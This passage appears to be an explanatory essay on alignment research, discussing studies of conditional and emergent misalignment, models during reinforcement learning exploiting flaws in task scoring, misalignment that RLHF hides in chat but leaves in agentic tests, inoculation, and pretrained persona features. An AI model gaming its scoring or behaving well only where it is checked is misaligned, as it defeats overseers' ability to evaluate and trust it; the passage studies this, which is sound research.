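Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, on models that had already gone through post-training. In each case, they deliberately added the harmful behaviour and knew which cue to test. Ordinary RLHF doesn't start with a harmful dataset such as poisonous recipes, so the rates they found can't be used to estimate how often released assistants behave this way.

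The most relevant evidence comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues discuss at length. During reinforcement learning, models learned to exploit flaws in how their tasks were scored, and they became more broadly misaligned as a result. RLHF on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model acted as an agent.

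Inoculation looked better in that study than in the small experiments. It reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The study's models learned from their own outputs and reasoned before answering, and Dubiński and colleagues found that both reduced conditional misalignment in their experiments. But Anthropic tested the models without the inoculation message, so the tests don't show how the models would have behaved with it or with something similar.

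The harmful behaviour in Anthropic's study came from an earlier stage of post-training, not from the base model. RLHF failed to remove part of it and made it harder to notice, but did not create it. For an ordinary assistant, the comparable worry is that RLHF teaches good behaviour in chats but leaves some of the base model's other characters available in other contexts. OpenAI's persona features give this some support, because features learned in pretraining could still make a post-trained model misbehave when researchers strengthened them. But it took steering or harmful fine-tuning to bring them out, so their existence doesn't show that any context alone would bring them out in an ordinary assistant.
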